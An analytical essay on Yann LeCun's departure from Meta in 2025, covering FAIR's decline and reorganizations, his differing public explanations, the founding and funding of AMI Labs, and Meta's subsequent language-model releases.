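At the lunch in December 2025, LeCun told Heikkilä that "baby" versions of his new architecture would appear within 12 months and larger ones a few years later. He did not define these versions, but he said the architecture would use something like emotions, meaning evaluations of past experience, to guide its predictions.

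By the autumn of 2026, AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to build world models, had not shown one in public. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, which follows the company up to August, found that AMI had published theoretical papers on JEPA but had not released a model or a demonstration. In July LeCun told the BBC that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027. The same month, he said at the RAISE Summit that AMI's video models could already detect impossible events in videos. That might count as an early version of a world model, but only people inside the company could check his claim.

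Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models and a co-author of the V-JEPA 2 paper, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

FutureSearch put the median date for a first public product or model at March 2028, and gave a 21% chance that a world model would beat the leading LLMs on a recognized benchmark before 2028. The forecaster admitted to believing in LLMs, which may have lowered the estimate. AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, told TechCrunch in July that world models complement LLMs and do not replace them, so he may not be trying to beat them on benchmarks.

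## What happened to FAIR before and after LeCun left

FAIR worked on other subjects besides world models. It became known for giving away software and models that researchers elsewhere built on, and some of these are still widely used.

### What FAIR gave to Meta and to the field

PyTorch, which FAIR released in 2017, is a programming library for building and training neural networks. Millions of people use it, according to Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions*. To train a network, a program has to work out for every weight whether raising it would make the error larger or smaller. PyTorch records each calculation as the program runs, then works backwards through the record to get the answers. Take a network with a single weight *w*, which predicts *wx* when the right answer is *y*:

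$$E = (wx - y)^2, \qquad \frac{dE}{dw} = 2x(wx - y)$$

If *w* is 2, *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, the prediction is 6, the error is 1 and the derivative is 6. The derivative is positive, so the program should lower *w*. Lowering it to 1.94 brings the prediction to 5.82 and the error down to 0.67. A large model needs billions of these derivatives at every step.

Some earlier tools required researchers to define the whole computation before running any of it. PyTorch records the computation anew on each run, so researchers can change the network in ordinary Python code and try again immediately. Meta transferred PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022, and the library's future no longer depends on FAIR.

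Segment Anything, a model from 2023, outlines objects in pictures. A user clicks on a spot or draws a box, and the model marks the pixels that belong to the object. Someone who clicks on a shirt might want a button, the shirt or the person wearing it, so the model offers three outlines and estimates how good each one is. To train it, FAIR's researchers had people correct the model's outlines, retrained it on the corrections, and repeated this until the model could outline objects on its own. FAIR released the model along with the resulting dataset, which has more than a billion outlines in 11 million images.

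DINO, a family of models that FAIR began in 2021, learns to recognize what is in a picture from unlabelled images. heise online's *Head of AI research leaves Meta* lists it with PyTorch and Llama among the projects Joelle Pineau was involved in.

In January 2026 LeCun told MIT Technology Review that FAIR had been extremely successful at research, but that Meta had been less successful at turning the research into technology and products. This criticism is too harsh if it covers all twelve years. Goldman reports that FAIR's work helped the company tag friends in photos and find extremist posts and hate speech. The first Llama also came from FAIR.

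### Where Meta put the laboratory

| From | FAIR's place in the company |
|---|---|
| December 2013 | A new laboratory under the chief technology officer |
| January 2018 | Under Jérôme Pesenti, alongside the Applied Machine Learning group |
| 2022 | Part of Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division |
| January 2024 | In one group with GenAI, under Chris Cox |
| June 2025 | Part of Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang |

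Goldman writes that the move into Reality Labs prompted many researchers to leave. That move came before ChatGPT, when Zuckerberg's main project was the metaverse, so FAIR had begun to lose standing before Meta turned to LLMs. A former FAIR leader called the 2024 move a "blow". Former employees told Goldman that Meta had steadily lowered the priority of open-ended research since then and shifted resources to GenAI's products.

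### "Dying a slow death"

Goldman talked to seven former Meta employees in April 2025, shortly after Pineau announced her departure. One said the laboratory had been "dying a slow death", and other former members of FAIR said much the same. At least eight top researchers had left in the previous year, and most of Llama's original authors had left before that. A researcher who left in 2021 remembered being able to propose a project in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition to his manager and start work on it. Another, who left in 2023 to found a start-up, thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point".

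These are former employees, and some had been gone for two years or more, so they knew FAIR's best period better than its condition in 2025. Their agreement is still some evidence, particularly that researchers had become more limited in what they could work on.

LeCun rejected the description, writing to Goldman, "This is most definitely not the death of FAIR." He called it "more like a new beginning", in which FAIR would concentrate on advanced machine intelligence (AMI), his name for systems that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as animals and people. Meta also said that its commitment to FAIR remained strong and that the laboratory would continue to focus on AMI. In spring 2025, then, FAIR's official purpose was LeCun's own research programme, whose name he later gave to the start-up he left Meta to found.

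He was also running the laboratory he was defending. Goldman reports that he was leading FAIR temporarily while Meta looked outside the company for Pineau's successor, a brief exception to his seven years away from its management.

Some former colleagues saw nothing scandalous in the decline. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019 and now runs Lightning AI, said researchers there had worked like professors, but with far more computing power and good pay. He called that a "honeymoon period" and the return to products a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer said it would be great if FAIR disappeared, because he thought a company that wants fundamental research should give universities money without conditions. A third former researcher expected companies to alternate between exploiting what they have and exploring, and to keep a small long-term team for when they return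 to exploring.

The cycle theory is the most favourable to Meta, but a laboratory can recover from a few years of low priority only if enough of its people stay, and people were leaving FAIR.

### Computing power

Goldman's sources said FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. Meta said it does not comment on how it divides computing resources. CNBC's sources, quoted by R&D World, later said FAIR competed with the product teams for computing power.

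The claim is plausible but hard to test. A group training a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters needs more processors than one training a video encoder with a billion, so a smaller allocation doesn't by itself show neglect. Better evidence would be how many experiments FAIR's researchers wanted to run and couldn't, or how long they waited, but the former employees gave no figures for either. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year and could have given FAIR more processors, but GenAI would then have had fewer to use in catching up with its competitors.

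### From Pineau to Fergus

Pineau announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta, the Associated Press reported. She told Goldman that exploratory research still had strong support at the company and that "the time was simply right for me personally". In her public post, she talked about making room for others, but heise online found that the post did not make her reason for leaving entirely clear. A departing executive would be unlikely to criticize her employer, so her statement is weak evidence that all was well, though it doesn't suggest that she left in protest either.

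Her successor was Rob Fergus. TechCrunch's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab* presented the appointment as an attempt to revitalize FAIR after researchers had left for start-ups and for GenAI. Those who moved to GenAI still worked for Meta, so the departures were only partly an exodus from the company. Fergus had co-founded FAIR, and he would have been an odd choice if Meta had wanted to wind it down.

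When Cox split GenAI in two on 27 May, FAIR stayed outside the new structure, according to Axios. On 30 June, Zuckerberg put "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" into MSL, in a memo that Fortune (2025) printed.

### What Meta wanted from FAIR inside the new division

Wang reorganized MSL in August. It was Meta's fourth restructuring of its AI work in six months, according to The Information, as cited by Capital Brief. The American Bazaar reported that Wang wanted to reach superintelligence sooner and admitted that reorganizations can be "disruptive". FAIR's job was now to supply TBD Lab with ideas for its large models.

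Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that FAIR would keep its long-term focus and that the reorganization involved no layoffs. According to The Verge, Wang had recently written on X that Meta was "truly only investing more and more" in the division.

Meta had never promised that FAIR could do research for its own sake. In April it had told Goldman that the laboratory's long-term goals "will ultimately allow us to build our best products", with better reasoning, planning and coding. Research that might improve some product in ten years fit that description. The August plan shortened the timeline, because a researcher who has to supply the next training run needs results about LLMs within months.

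### The October 2025 cuts

On 22 October Wang told staff that Meta was cutting roughly 600 jobs in MSL. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported that the cuts affected FAIR, the AI product teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab, which was still hiring. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the report to Roth (*Meta is axing 600 roles across its AI division*).

Neowin's article opens by saying that all 600 people belonged to FAIR, then mentions the other two groups a few lines later. Axios gave no breakdown, and the available numbers allow only a rough idea of FAIR's share:

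- R&D World puts MSL at just under 3,000 people after the cuts, which implies about 3,600 before them. Meta therefore cut about one job in six.
- FAIR had around 1,000 employees in April, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites. If it was still that size and lost one job in six, about 170 of the cuts were at FAIR.
- At least 318 of the jobs were at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park. That figure covers every team there, and FAIR also had people in New York, Paris, London and elsewhere.

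The estimate of 170 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because FAIR had been losing people since April and managers did not have to cut evenly. CTech's *Meta lays off 600 in AI shakeup* could not establish whether the cuts affected FAIR's researchers in Tel Aviv. SiliconANGLE reported that some of the laboratory's senior directors lost their jobs. That would hurt FAIR more than losing the same number of other staff, since directors choose projects and recruit the people to do them.

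Not all 600 people whose jobs were cut necessarily left Meta. Wang encouraged them to apply for other positions there, and the company expected most of them to find one. According to R&D World, affected staff lost access to internal systems immediately, their employment was due to end on 21 November, and their severance was 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service.

Wang gave bureaucracy as the reason. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would be "more load-bearing". Axios reported that Zuckerberg had become concerned months earlier that Meta's existing AI efforts were not producing the breakthroughs or performance it needed.

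The bureaucracy argument makes sense for a group that must agree on one large model and release it. It applies less clearly to cutting a research laboratory, where researchers can pursue separate ideas without asking one another's permission. Zuckerberg's concern better explains why FAIR was included in the cuts. Meta was hiring expensive researchers for TBD Lab in the same weeks, including Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, so it wasn't simply trying to save money on AI. Wang's claim that Meta was investing more and more could be true of the division but not of FAIR.

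### LeCun's description of the new FAIR

On The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025, LeCun said Meta was pushing FAIR towards shorter projects, with less emphasis on publishing and more on helping the LLM teams. He also said the group behind Segment Anything had moved to the product side.

In April, when he was FAIR's temporary head, LeCun told Goldman that the laboratory was about to concentrate on long-term goals. He may have been hiding his doubts, but he may also have believed it, and the plans could have changed afterwards. Between April and December, Meta put FAIR under Wang, gave it the job of supplying TBD Lab and cut its staff. LeCun's December description agrees with Wang's August memo on the main point, which makes it more reliable than most of what he has said about Meta's internal affairs.

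Meta's transfer of the Segment Anything group to a product team can count for or against the company. FAIR lost a team with a record of open releases. But LeCun's standing complaint was that Meta failed to turn FAIR's research into products, and moving the researchers is one of the more direct ways to fix that.

The change in publication affected FAIR's mission more directly. Goldman quotes that mission as advancing AI "through open research for the benefit of all". LeCun's remark suggests that managers' priorities changed as well as the review of papers. If managers judge researchers by their help with LLMs, the number of papers will fall even if the reviewers approve every one.

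LeCun thinks the whole American industry is making a mistake by becoming less transparent. He told MIT Technology Review that companies feel they must do so as competition grows, and he described OpenAI and Anthropic as closed. He was less definite about Meta, saying only that we would see.

### The robotics group

LeCun disclosed the closure of FAIR's robotics group in the same interview, when asked about Zuckerberg's leadership. He said Zuckerberg had made choices he believed were best for the company, but that he himself might not have agreed with all of them. His example was the closure of the robotics group, which he considered a strategic mistake. He added that he was not FAIR's director, that people make decisions rationally, and that there was no reason to be upset.

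This is close to a direct disagreement with Zuckerberg over research, though a mild one. LeCun did not say that Zuckerberg personally closed the group or that the two had argued about it. He did not give a date, the number of people involved or Meta's reasons, and he is the only named source for the closure.

LeCun could argue with good reason that a world model that predicts the effects of actions has to be tested on something that acts. The V-JEPA 2 researchers had to run their system on real robot arms to learn that it depended on where they put the camera. A laboratory without roboticists will find such problems late. Meta could reply that it sold no robots and that outsiders would do this work with its models at no charge. Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, a blog post from July 2026, describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses Segment Anything and DINO in robots that assist people.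 That arrangement serves Meta well when the models are already useful to roboticists, but less well for a model like V-JEPA 2-AC, which still needed its own developers on site with the robot.

LeCun admits that he did not run FAIR, which also limits how much he can blame others. He told MIT Technology Review that he had more or less hated being its director and was not good at managing careers. When he left the post in 2018, he gave up the authority to decide which groups the laboratory kept.

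### FAIR in 2026

Reliable figures for FAIR in 2026 are hard to find. The estimate of 1,000 employees predates the October cuts. Logothetis reports in *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI* that Meta has since laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. It is unclear how many of them worked at FAIR.

It is also unclear whether Fergus still leads the laboratory. In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, as vice-president of AI research, the title Pineau held while running FAIR. Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, calls her the company's AI research chief, which does not mean she heads FAIR. *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that she answers to Nat Friedman, who took over products and applied research in the 2025 reorganization.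 It links her appointment to Meta's wish to make AI agents more secure, and says that several colleagues from her security start-up, Virtue AI, came with her.

Song's appointment suggests that Meta now expects research to serve its products. She is an eminent academic, as LeCun was in 2013, and the most cited researcher in her field. But Meta hired her to work on a problem its products already have, and she reports to an executive whose job has been to build products.

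Meta's website suggests the same. On 2 September 2026, the company announced a new language model in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), a post on a site called Meta AI Research. The post is signed by Meta Superintelligence Labs and describes a model for coding and agents, which Meta offers through its own coding tool and a paid developer service. Ten years earlier, a reader would have expected to find FAIR's papers on a site with that name, though the name is thin evidence of what goes on in a laboratory.

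Meta still publicizes open releases. The Pittsburgh post appears under the heading "Open Source", and the company keeps a public list of papers and an archive of research code. However, Segment Anything and DINO both date from before the reorganization. Meta's continued promotion of them shows that it values FAIR's older work, but does not show that FAIR is still free to release new work on the same terms.

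Even a full count of papers would be hard to interpret. Meta's list covers the whole company. Research also often takes a year to reach print, so many papers from 2026 will describe projects that began under the old rules. A drop in the count could mean that reviewers were blocking papers, that researchers had switched to work for TBD Lab, or only that fewer researchers were left.

Some of LeCun's former Meta colleagues now work at AMI Labs, including Michael Rabbat, from the V-JEPA 2 team, and Alex LeBrun, who had worked in Meta's AI division. There is no reliable count of how many have moved, and these two alone don't show a mass departure. But on a specialized project, losing one senior researcher who knows how the system works can matter more than losing a dozen people elsewhere.

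### Whether his departure changed the laboratory

Most of the changes to FAIR came before LeCun announced on 19 November 2025 that he was leaving. By then Meta had moved Llama to GenAI, put the lab under Wang, added the review of papers and cut jobs. LeCun gave no date for the closure of the robotics group, so it may have come later, but he spoke of it as a decision made while he was still at Meta.

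LeCun's presence had not prevented any of this. He was FAIR's temporary head in April 2025 and its chief scientist for the rest of the year, had won a Turing Award, and had known Zuckerberg personally since 2013. Since that was not enough to protect the laboratory, it probably would have continued in the same direction had he stayed. He may have slowed the changes, because a manager who wanted to end FAIR's work on world models in 2025 would have had to explain it to him. After December, nobody of his standing was there to object.

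LeCun's departure is therefore most likely to have affected world-model research. Meta had named AMI as FAIR's focus in April 2025, but LeCun, who invented the programme, and at least one of the people who made its largest model now work on it elsewhere. The test will be whether FAIR starts new projects of this kind without them. Papers from the first half of 2026 are not enough to judge this by, because LeCun may have helped plan the research in them before he left.

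## The departure and how LeCun's reasons differ between his statements

LeCun was already unhappy at Meta by September 2025, according to The Information's sources. On 11 November, the Financial Times broke the news that he was leaving. LeCun declined to comment, and Meta did not immediately respond. Two people familiar with the matter said his next venture would continue his work on world models.

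LeCun told Heikkilä that the story "basically pushed us to accelerate the calendar," though her article does not give the original timetable. He announced his departure eight days after the story appeared, and his employment ended about six weeks later. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, sent him a WhatsApp message when the news came out. LeCun would not reveal what it said, but hinted that Macron was pleased the company would have a strong connection to France.

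### What LeCun told Zuckerberg

In WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* (March 2026), LeCun said he went to see Zuckerberg "sometime in November" and told him he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", where other companies would share the cost. LeCun recalled Zuckerberg answering, "OK, we can work together." LeCun is the only source for this exchange. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026) repeats the remarks from WIRED.

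The date of the meeting slightly affects how to read Zuckerberg's offer to work together. If the two men met before 11 November, he was replying in private to a colleague of twelve years, but if they met afterwards, LeCun's plans were already in the newspapers and the offer was the least embarrassing reply he could give. The Financial Times reported only that LeCun had told associates of his plans, not whether he had told Zuckerberg.

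LeCun's claim of "cheaper" makes sense for Meta, since other companies would pay most of the cost. "Faster" is harder to explain, because no start-up could match Meta's computing budget, but it is more plausible if LeCun could not get much of that budget. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* cites Bloomberg reports that he had struggled to secure money for fundamental research while Meta spent billions on new projects and recruits. He did not mention this in the WIRED interview, where he said Zuckerberg had "always been very supportive" of research on world models.

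### The announcement and the partnership

On Wednesday, 19 November, LeCun told Meta's staff in a memo that he was leaving, and he also posted the news publicly. Bloomberg obtained the memo (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025). AP's *Meta’s chief AI scientist Yann LeCun to leave Meta* gives the same date. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, puts the announcement a day earlier, probably by mistake.

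The post was warm. LeCun called the creation of FAIR his proudest non-technical accomplishment. He thanked Zuckerberg, Andrew Bosworth, Chris Cox and Mike Schroepfer, the executive who first asked him to join in 2013. The Decoder's list of the people he thanked does not include Wang, his manager. This may not have been a snub, since LeCun was thanking people for their continued support and Wang had been at Meta for only five months.

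LeCun also wrote that Meta would be a partner of the new company, which he put down to its "continued interest and support", as Sriram reported. It is hard to find out what the word meant in practice:

- On the day of the announcement, a person familiar with Meta's plans told Bloomberg that the details were still being finalized. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the partnership but gave no details, according to Business Insider's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*.
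- LeCun then said that Meta would not invest, as Business Insider's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun says the Big Tech giant won't* reported. Smith repeated this on 19 December.
- In January LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta might become the company's first customer.
- In March he told WIRED that he was talking to Meta about collaborating, perhaps on assistants for its smart glasses.

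Four months after the announcement, the two sides were still discussing what to do together. They seem to have expressed goodwill but not yet signed a contract. The start-up's other partners had committed more. WIRED names Toyota and Samsung as companies the start-up would work with first, and Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup* lists both as investors.

Meta and LeCun both had reasons to use the word anyway. Meta's shares had fallen 12.6% in late October, wiping out almost $240 billion in market value, after Zuckerberg signalled that spending on AI would rise again. Losing a Turing Award winner three weeks later sounded less alarming if he would be a partner. LeCun gained a possible first customer and could tell investors that his old employer still believed in the research.

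LeCun did not need a partnership to go on using his ideas, because FAIR had published its work on JEPA and other researchers could build on it. Open publication, which he remembers demanding in 2013, made it much easier for him to leave in 2025. If Meta had kept the method secret, he would have had to negotiate for it or start again.

### Five explanations in six months

LeCun explained himself many times between November 2025 and May 2026. These five statements show how his emphasis changed:

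| Statement | Reason stressed | Towards Zuckerberg | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, November 2025 | An independent company could take the research into more industries | Thanks him by name | Colleagues, the press and possible investors |
| The Information Bottleneck, December 2025 | LLMs are the wrong route, and Meta wants shorter, less open research | Criticizes the company's direction | People who follow AI research |
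| Heikkilä, January 2026 | Staying was politically difficult, and some uses of world models did not interest Meta | Mixed: he liked the research, but sidelined GenAI | Readers of a financial newspaper |
| MIT Technology Review, January 2026 | Demand for an open AI company that is neither American nor Chinese | Polite, with some disagreement | Readers interested in technology |
| Unsupervised Learning, May 2026 | Meta moved from exploratory research to products | The episode's description does not mention him | Founders, researchers and investors |

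LeCun gave his most diplomatic reason in the announcement. Capital Brief quotes him as saying that "an independent entity" was a way to maximize the impact of the research. He added that many of the technology's uses would lie outside Meta's business, according to the text in SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025). He was going to work at Meta for another six weeks and was unlikely to complain about its staff in a memo addressed to them.

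By December LeCun was less careful, although Meta still employed him. On The Information Bottleneck, he called the LLM route to superintelligence "complete bullshit". He also told the AI-Pulse conference that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotized" by generative AI and that research like his had to go elsewhere, "to Paris". Geography cannot be the whole explanation, because FAIR had run a laboratory in Paris since 2015 and LeCun had worked from New York throughout. He presumably meant that people at the big Californian companies all believed the same thing. Working for one of those companies from a distance would have only partly removed him from that consensus.

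The lunch interview is the harshest of the five, and the only one in which he describes staying as politically difficult. Less than three weeks after it appeared, MIT Technology Review asked him about Zuckerberg's leadership and whether he had any hard feelings. He replied mildly and mentioned the closure of the robotics group.

The change of tone may have several causes. LeCun had just watched newspapers around the world repeat his remarks about Wang, and may have decided to be more tactful about a possible customer. The format also made a difference. MIT Technology Review printed edited questions and answers, mostly about the new company, while Heikkilä wrote a narrative after a three-and-a-half-hour lunch with him. He could easily sound angrier in her article even if his mood was the same.

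The last of the five, Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 86* (2026), came out on 15 May. It promises "the real story behind his departure from Meta", which it sums up as LeCun having had no technical influence on Llama. According to the chapter times, he spent about two and a half minutes on why he left, then almost twelve on his reflections about FAIR. French Tech Journal summarizes him as saying that Meta turned from exploratory research towards product development, which affected innovative projects. He had made a similar complaint about the company's priorities in December.

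These accounts differ mostly in what they leave out. A scientist can leave both because his office has become unpleasant and because he sees better uses for his work elsewhere, but he will probably mention only the second reason in a farewell post.

### Jet engines, steelworks and other uses outside Meta

The reason LeCun has given most consistently for leaving is that world models don't fit Meta's business. He mentioned it in November, to Heikkilä and to WIRED, and again in July 2026, when The Next Web reported him as saying that the first uses of world models would be industrial and that Meta was built to connect people, not to sell process control.

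His examples include jet engines, steelworks and chemical plants, which have thousands of sensors. A world model of an engine would learn from past readings how the engine behaves. Given the present readings *s* and a proposed setting of the controls *a*, it would predict the next readings:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

An operator could try many settings in the model, feed each prediction back in to look further ahead, and choose the settings that save fuel or reduce emissions before adjusting the real engine. The robot arm in the V-JEPA 2 experiments chose its movements in much the same way. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that no existing technique can model such a system as a whole. But engineers already simulate engines from the equations of physics, so he will have to show that a learned model captures something useful that their simulations miss, such as the wear on a particular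 engine.

Some of AMI's investors have an obvious use for this. Besides Toyota and Samsung, Global Finance lists Groupe Industriel Marcel Dassault, the holding company behind the aircraft maker. Their investments are some evidence that LeCun's interest in industrial uses was more than a polite excuse for leaving, though nobody has published how much each invested.

Smart glasses are the main exception. A model that tracks what the wearer is doing and predicts the next step would suit Meta well, and LeCun has suggested this use to both MIT Technology Review and WIRED. So Meta had a reason to pay for part of the research, but not to become a supplier to factories.

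### Investors and secrecy

A second reason is that LeCun no longer needed to work for a large company to fund long-term research. Heikkilä wrote that LeCun had no trouble finding investors. When he joined Facebook in 2013, he needed a rich company to pay for a laboratory of the size he wanted, but by late 2025 he could expect to raise hundreds of millions of dollars within months of leaving.

This made LeCun's departure possible and helps explain its timing, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to leave, because he could have ignored the offers if he had been content.

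His third reason is that industrial laboratories publish less than they used to. MIT Technology Review reports him saying that investors like the idea of open models because many small start-ups cannot afford to train their own and consider it risky to depend on another company's closed model. He also thinks that many governments want some control over AI and would welcome a company that is neither American nor Chinese.

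LeCun had a specific reason to worry about secrecy, since Meta had recently tightened its review of FAIR's papers. But AMI, the company he founded, could face the same problem. It plans to build open-source technology, according to WIRED, but a manufacturer that supplies data from its engines may not want competitors to read what AMI learned from them. LeCun would then have to choose, as Meta did, between keeping a customer and publishing the research.

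### How much weight to give "politically difficult"

Heikkilä printed the phrase "politically difficult" without quotation marks, so it may be her summary rather than LeCun's wording. It most likely refers to office politics, because her next sentence contrasts Zuckerberg, who liked the world-model research, with recruits who were "LLM-pilled". It could also refer to national politics. LeCun was a public critic of Donald Trump, and The Decoder wrote in November that political differences had reportedly deepened his rift with Zuckerberg, who supported parts of Trump's economic policy. However, the interview does not connect LeCun's exit to Trump.

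Evidence from before the interview suggests that office politics mattered. SiliconANGLE quoted a Bloomberg report that LeCun had "clashed with others internally". The Information's October report of his discontent also suggests this. The Decoder later went further, writing that LeCun had considered leaving in mid-2025 after structural changes reduced his team's influence. None of these reports cites jet engines as a cause of his discontent.

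The order of events suggests that trouble at work made LeCun willing to leave, and that he chose where to go because of the industrial uses and the investors. He had done research at Meta for twelve years without needing heavy industry as a customer. But trouble at work alone might have sent him back to full-time research at NYU, where he already had a post and students and would not have had a manager from Scale AI.

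LeCun told WIRED that as JEPA was improving, Meta changed its strategy to catch up on LLMs and follow its competitors, which he said was "not my interest." This is probably his best short explanation. It attributes his departure mainly to disagreement with Meta's direction, which Zuckerberg was responsible for, and doesn't depend on a personal quarrel.

Some outsiders thought Zuckerberg had pushed LeCun out. Yuchen Jin, an executive at the computing company Hyperbolic, wrote on X that LeCun had never believed LLMs would lead to general intelligence and that "Zuck's patience ran out." *How Meta's highest-paid employee made its chief scientist do what he told* repeats the post. Jin was interpreting the decision to put LeCun under Wang, not reporting something he had witnessed. Zuckerberg may well have been glad to avoid further public arguments about LLMs, but neither he nor LeCun has called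 the departure a dismissal.

### AMI Labs

LeCun is executive chair of his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which is based in Paris and has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. On 18 December 2025, while still at Meta, he announced that its chief executive would be Alex LeBrun, a French entrepreneur whose earlier start-up, Wit.ai, had been bought by Facebook. LeBrun then worked under LeCun at FAIR, according to TechCrunch's *Who's behind AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's 'world model' startup*. He later ran Nabla, which makes AI for health care. Smith reported that Nabla would get first access to AMI's models and that LeBrun would stay on at Nabla as chairman and chief AI scientist.

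WIRED names four other co-founders:

- Michael Rabbat, formerly Meta's director of research science
- Laurent Solly, who stepped down as Meta's vice-president for Europe in December 2025
- Pascale Fung, formerly a senior director of AI research at Meta
- Saining Xie, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who became chief science officer

At least five of the six founders, counting LeCun, had worked for Meta. They included a senior business executive as well as researchers, so LeCun had recruited from outside his own laboratory.

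LeCun's new position is close to the one he gave up; the main difference is that the whole company now exists to pursue his idea. He told Heikkilä that he couldn't be a chief executive because he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old", and that being chair would let him do research as freely as he had at Meta. He keeps his post at NYU and teaches one class a year. Briefly's *Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun says he hated being a manager* quotes him saying, "I can do management, but I don't like doing it." He had turned down running the business, as he had once handed over the management of FAIR.

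In December 2025 AMI was trying to raise €500 million, about $586 million, at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion. On 10 March 2026 it announced $1.03 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) specifies that the final valuation, again $3.5 billion, does not include the new money. The investors therefore received a share of about

$$\frac{1.03}{3.5 + 1.03} \approx 23\%$$

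If the December valuation also left out the new money, the smaller sum would have bought investors about 14%. AMI raised more than it had planned by selling a larger stake, without raising the price. Oreskovic (2026) called it Europe's largest seed round (a company's first substantial investment). LeCun called it only "probably the largest" for a European company, in a post quoted in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* (Hawley, 2026).

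Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money, led the round together. According to the description of the Unsupervised Learning episode, AMI took no venture capital from Silicon Valley. That claim covers only venture capital, since Nvidia, a chipmaker based there, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, both invested.

### LeCun's incentives as a witness

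LeCun gave the first four of the five statements while he was raising this money. AMI had no revenue, so investors were paying for his reputation and for the argument that the rest of the industry had made a mistake. His claims that LLMs were a dead end and that Meta's recruits had fallen for them therefore also promoted his company.

LeCun's kind words about Zuckerberg were also useful with investors, who would ask why Meta was letting go of research it had funded for years. The most reassuring answer is that Zuckerberg admired the research but had no use for a business in engines and factories. LeCun told Business Insider almost exactly this about his architecture, saying that Zuckerberg "really likes" the project and "thinks maybe that's the future". This may be true, but LeCun would have had good reason to emphasize it even if it weren't. Meta's decision not to invest doesn't show whether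 it is true, because the reports do not say whether LeCun offered Meta a share.

LeCun made the fifth statement after his funding had arrived, but his audience still included investors. He was speaking on *Unsupervised Learning with Jacob Effron*, a podcast for builders, researchers and investors run by Redpoint Ventures, a venture capital fund. He predicted that the industry would recognize the change of approach by early 2027. As a founder who will need more money and staff, he has an incentive to be optimistic about that date.

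Still, much suggests that LeCun was being candid. He told the Financial Times in 2024 that LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence, when he had no company to promote and his employer was spending heavily on them. He also risked losing business by calling Wang inexperienced in a newspaper read by executives, since Wang ran the division most likely to sign an agreement with AMI. Someone concerned only with fundraising would have left out that remark and the admission about the Llama 4 results. LeCun also told Heikkilä that his own method might face an obstacle nobody had seen yet.

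In July 2026, four months after the funding round closed, LeCun was still saying that Zuckerberg had backed the research and that Meta's direction was the problem. If he had invented this friendly account to reassure investors, he could have dropped it by then, though he may still have hoped for Meta's business.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LeCun, mostly sided with him over the exit. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he calls it an "ugly departure", mentions both LeCun's arrogance and his commitment to science, and doubts that the new company will succeed. Marcus is himself sceptical of LLMs, so he is not a neutral judge of Meta's strategy, but he had no obvious reason to flatter LeCun.

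LeCun's remarks about his discontent at Meta deserve more trust than his descriptions of what Zuckerberg thought. He knew his own reasons, and he had little to gain from complaining about Meta, a possible customer. He is the only source for Zuckerberg's opinion of world models, and each account he gave of it helped him.

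## What Meta's faster language-model programme produced by late 2026

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over three months after LeCun's employment ended. From July onwards, Meta released at least one new model a month. The models' results are the first real evidence on three things LeCun told Heikkilä: that a company falls behind when it keeps to proven methods, that many more people would leave, and that the future would show whether Meta's expensive hiring was a good idea.

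### Zuckerberg's case for the strategy

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He claimed that others in the industry wanted to use it to automate all valuable work. He said Meta would instead give each person an assistant that knew them well and helped with their own goals, mainly through glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. He thought the rest of the decade would probably be "the decisive period" for the technology, which helps explain why he was in a hurry while LeCun was asking for patience over roughly the same years.

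Zuckerberg did not mention language models in the letter, and LeCun could have agreed with parts of it, since glasses that follow what a person is doing would benefit from a world model. Zuckerberg's hires and what they built show his commitment to LLMs more clearly. He also did not explain in the letter why he wanted a small team. Wang came closer to explaining this when he blamed bureaucracy for the October 2025 cuts. A small team also leaves more computing power for each researcher.

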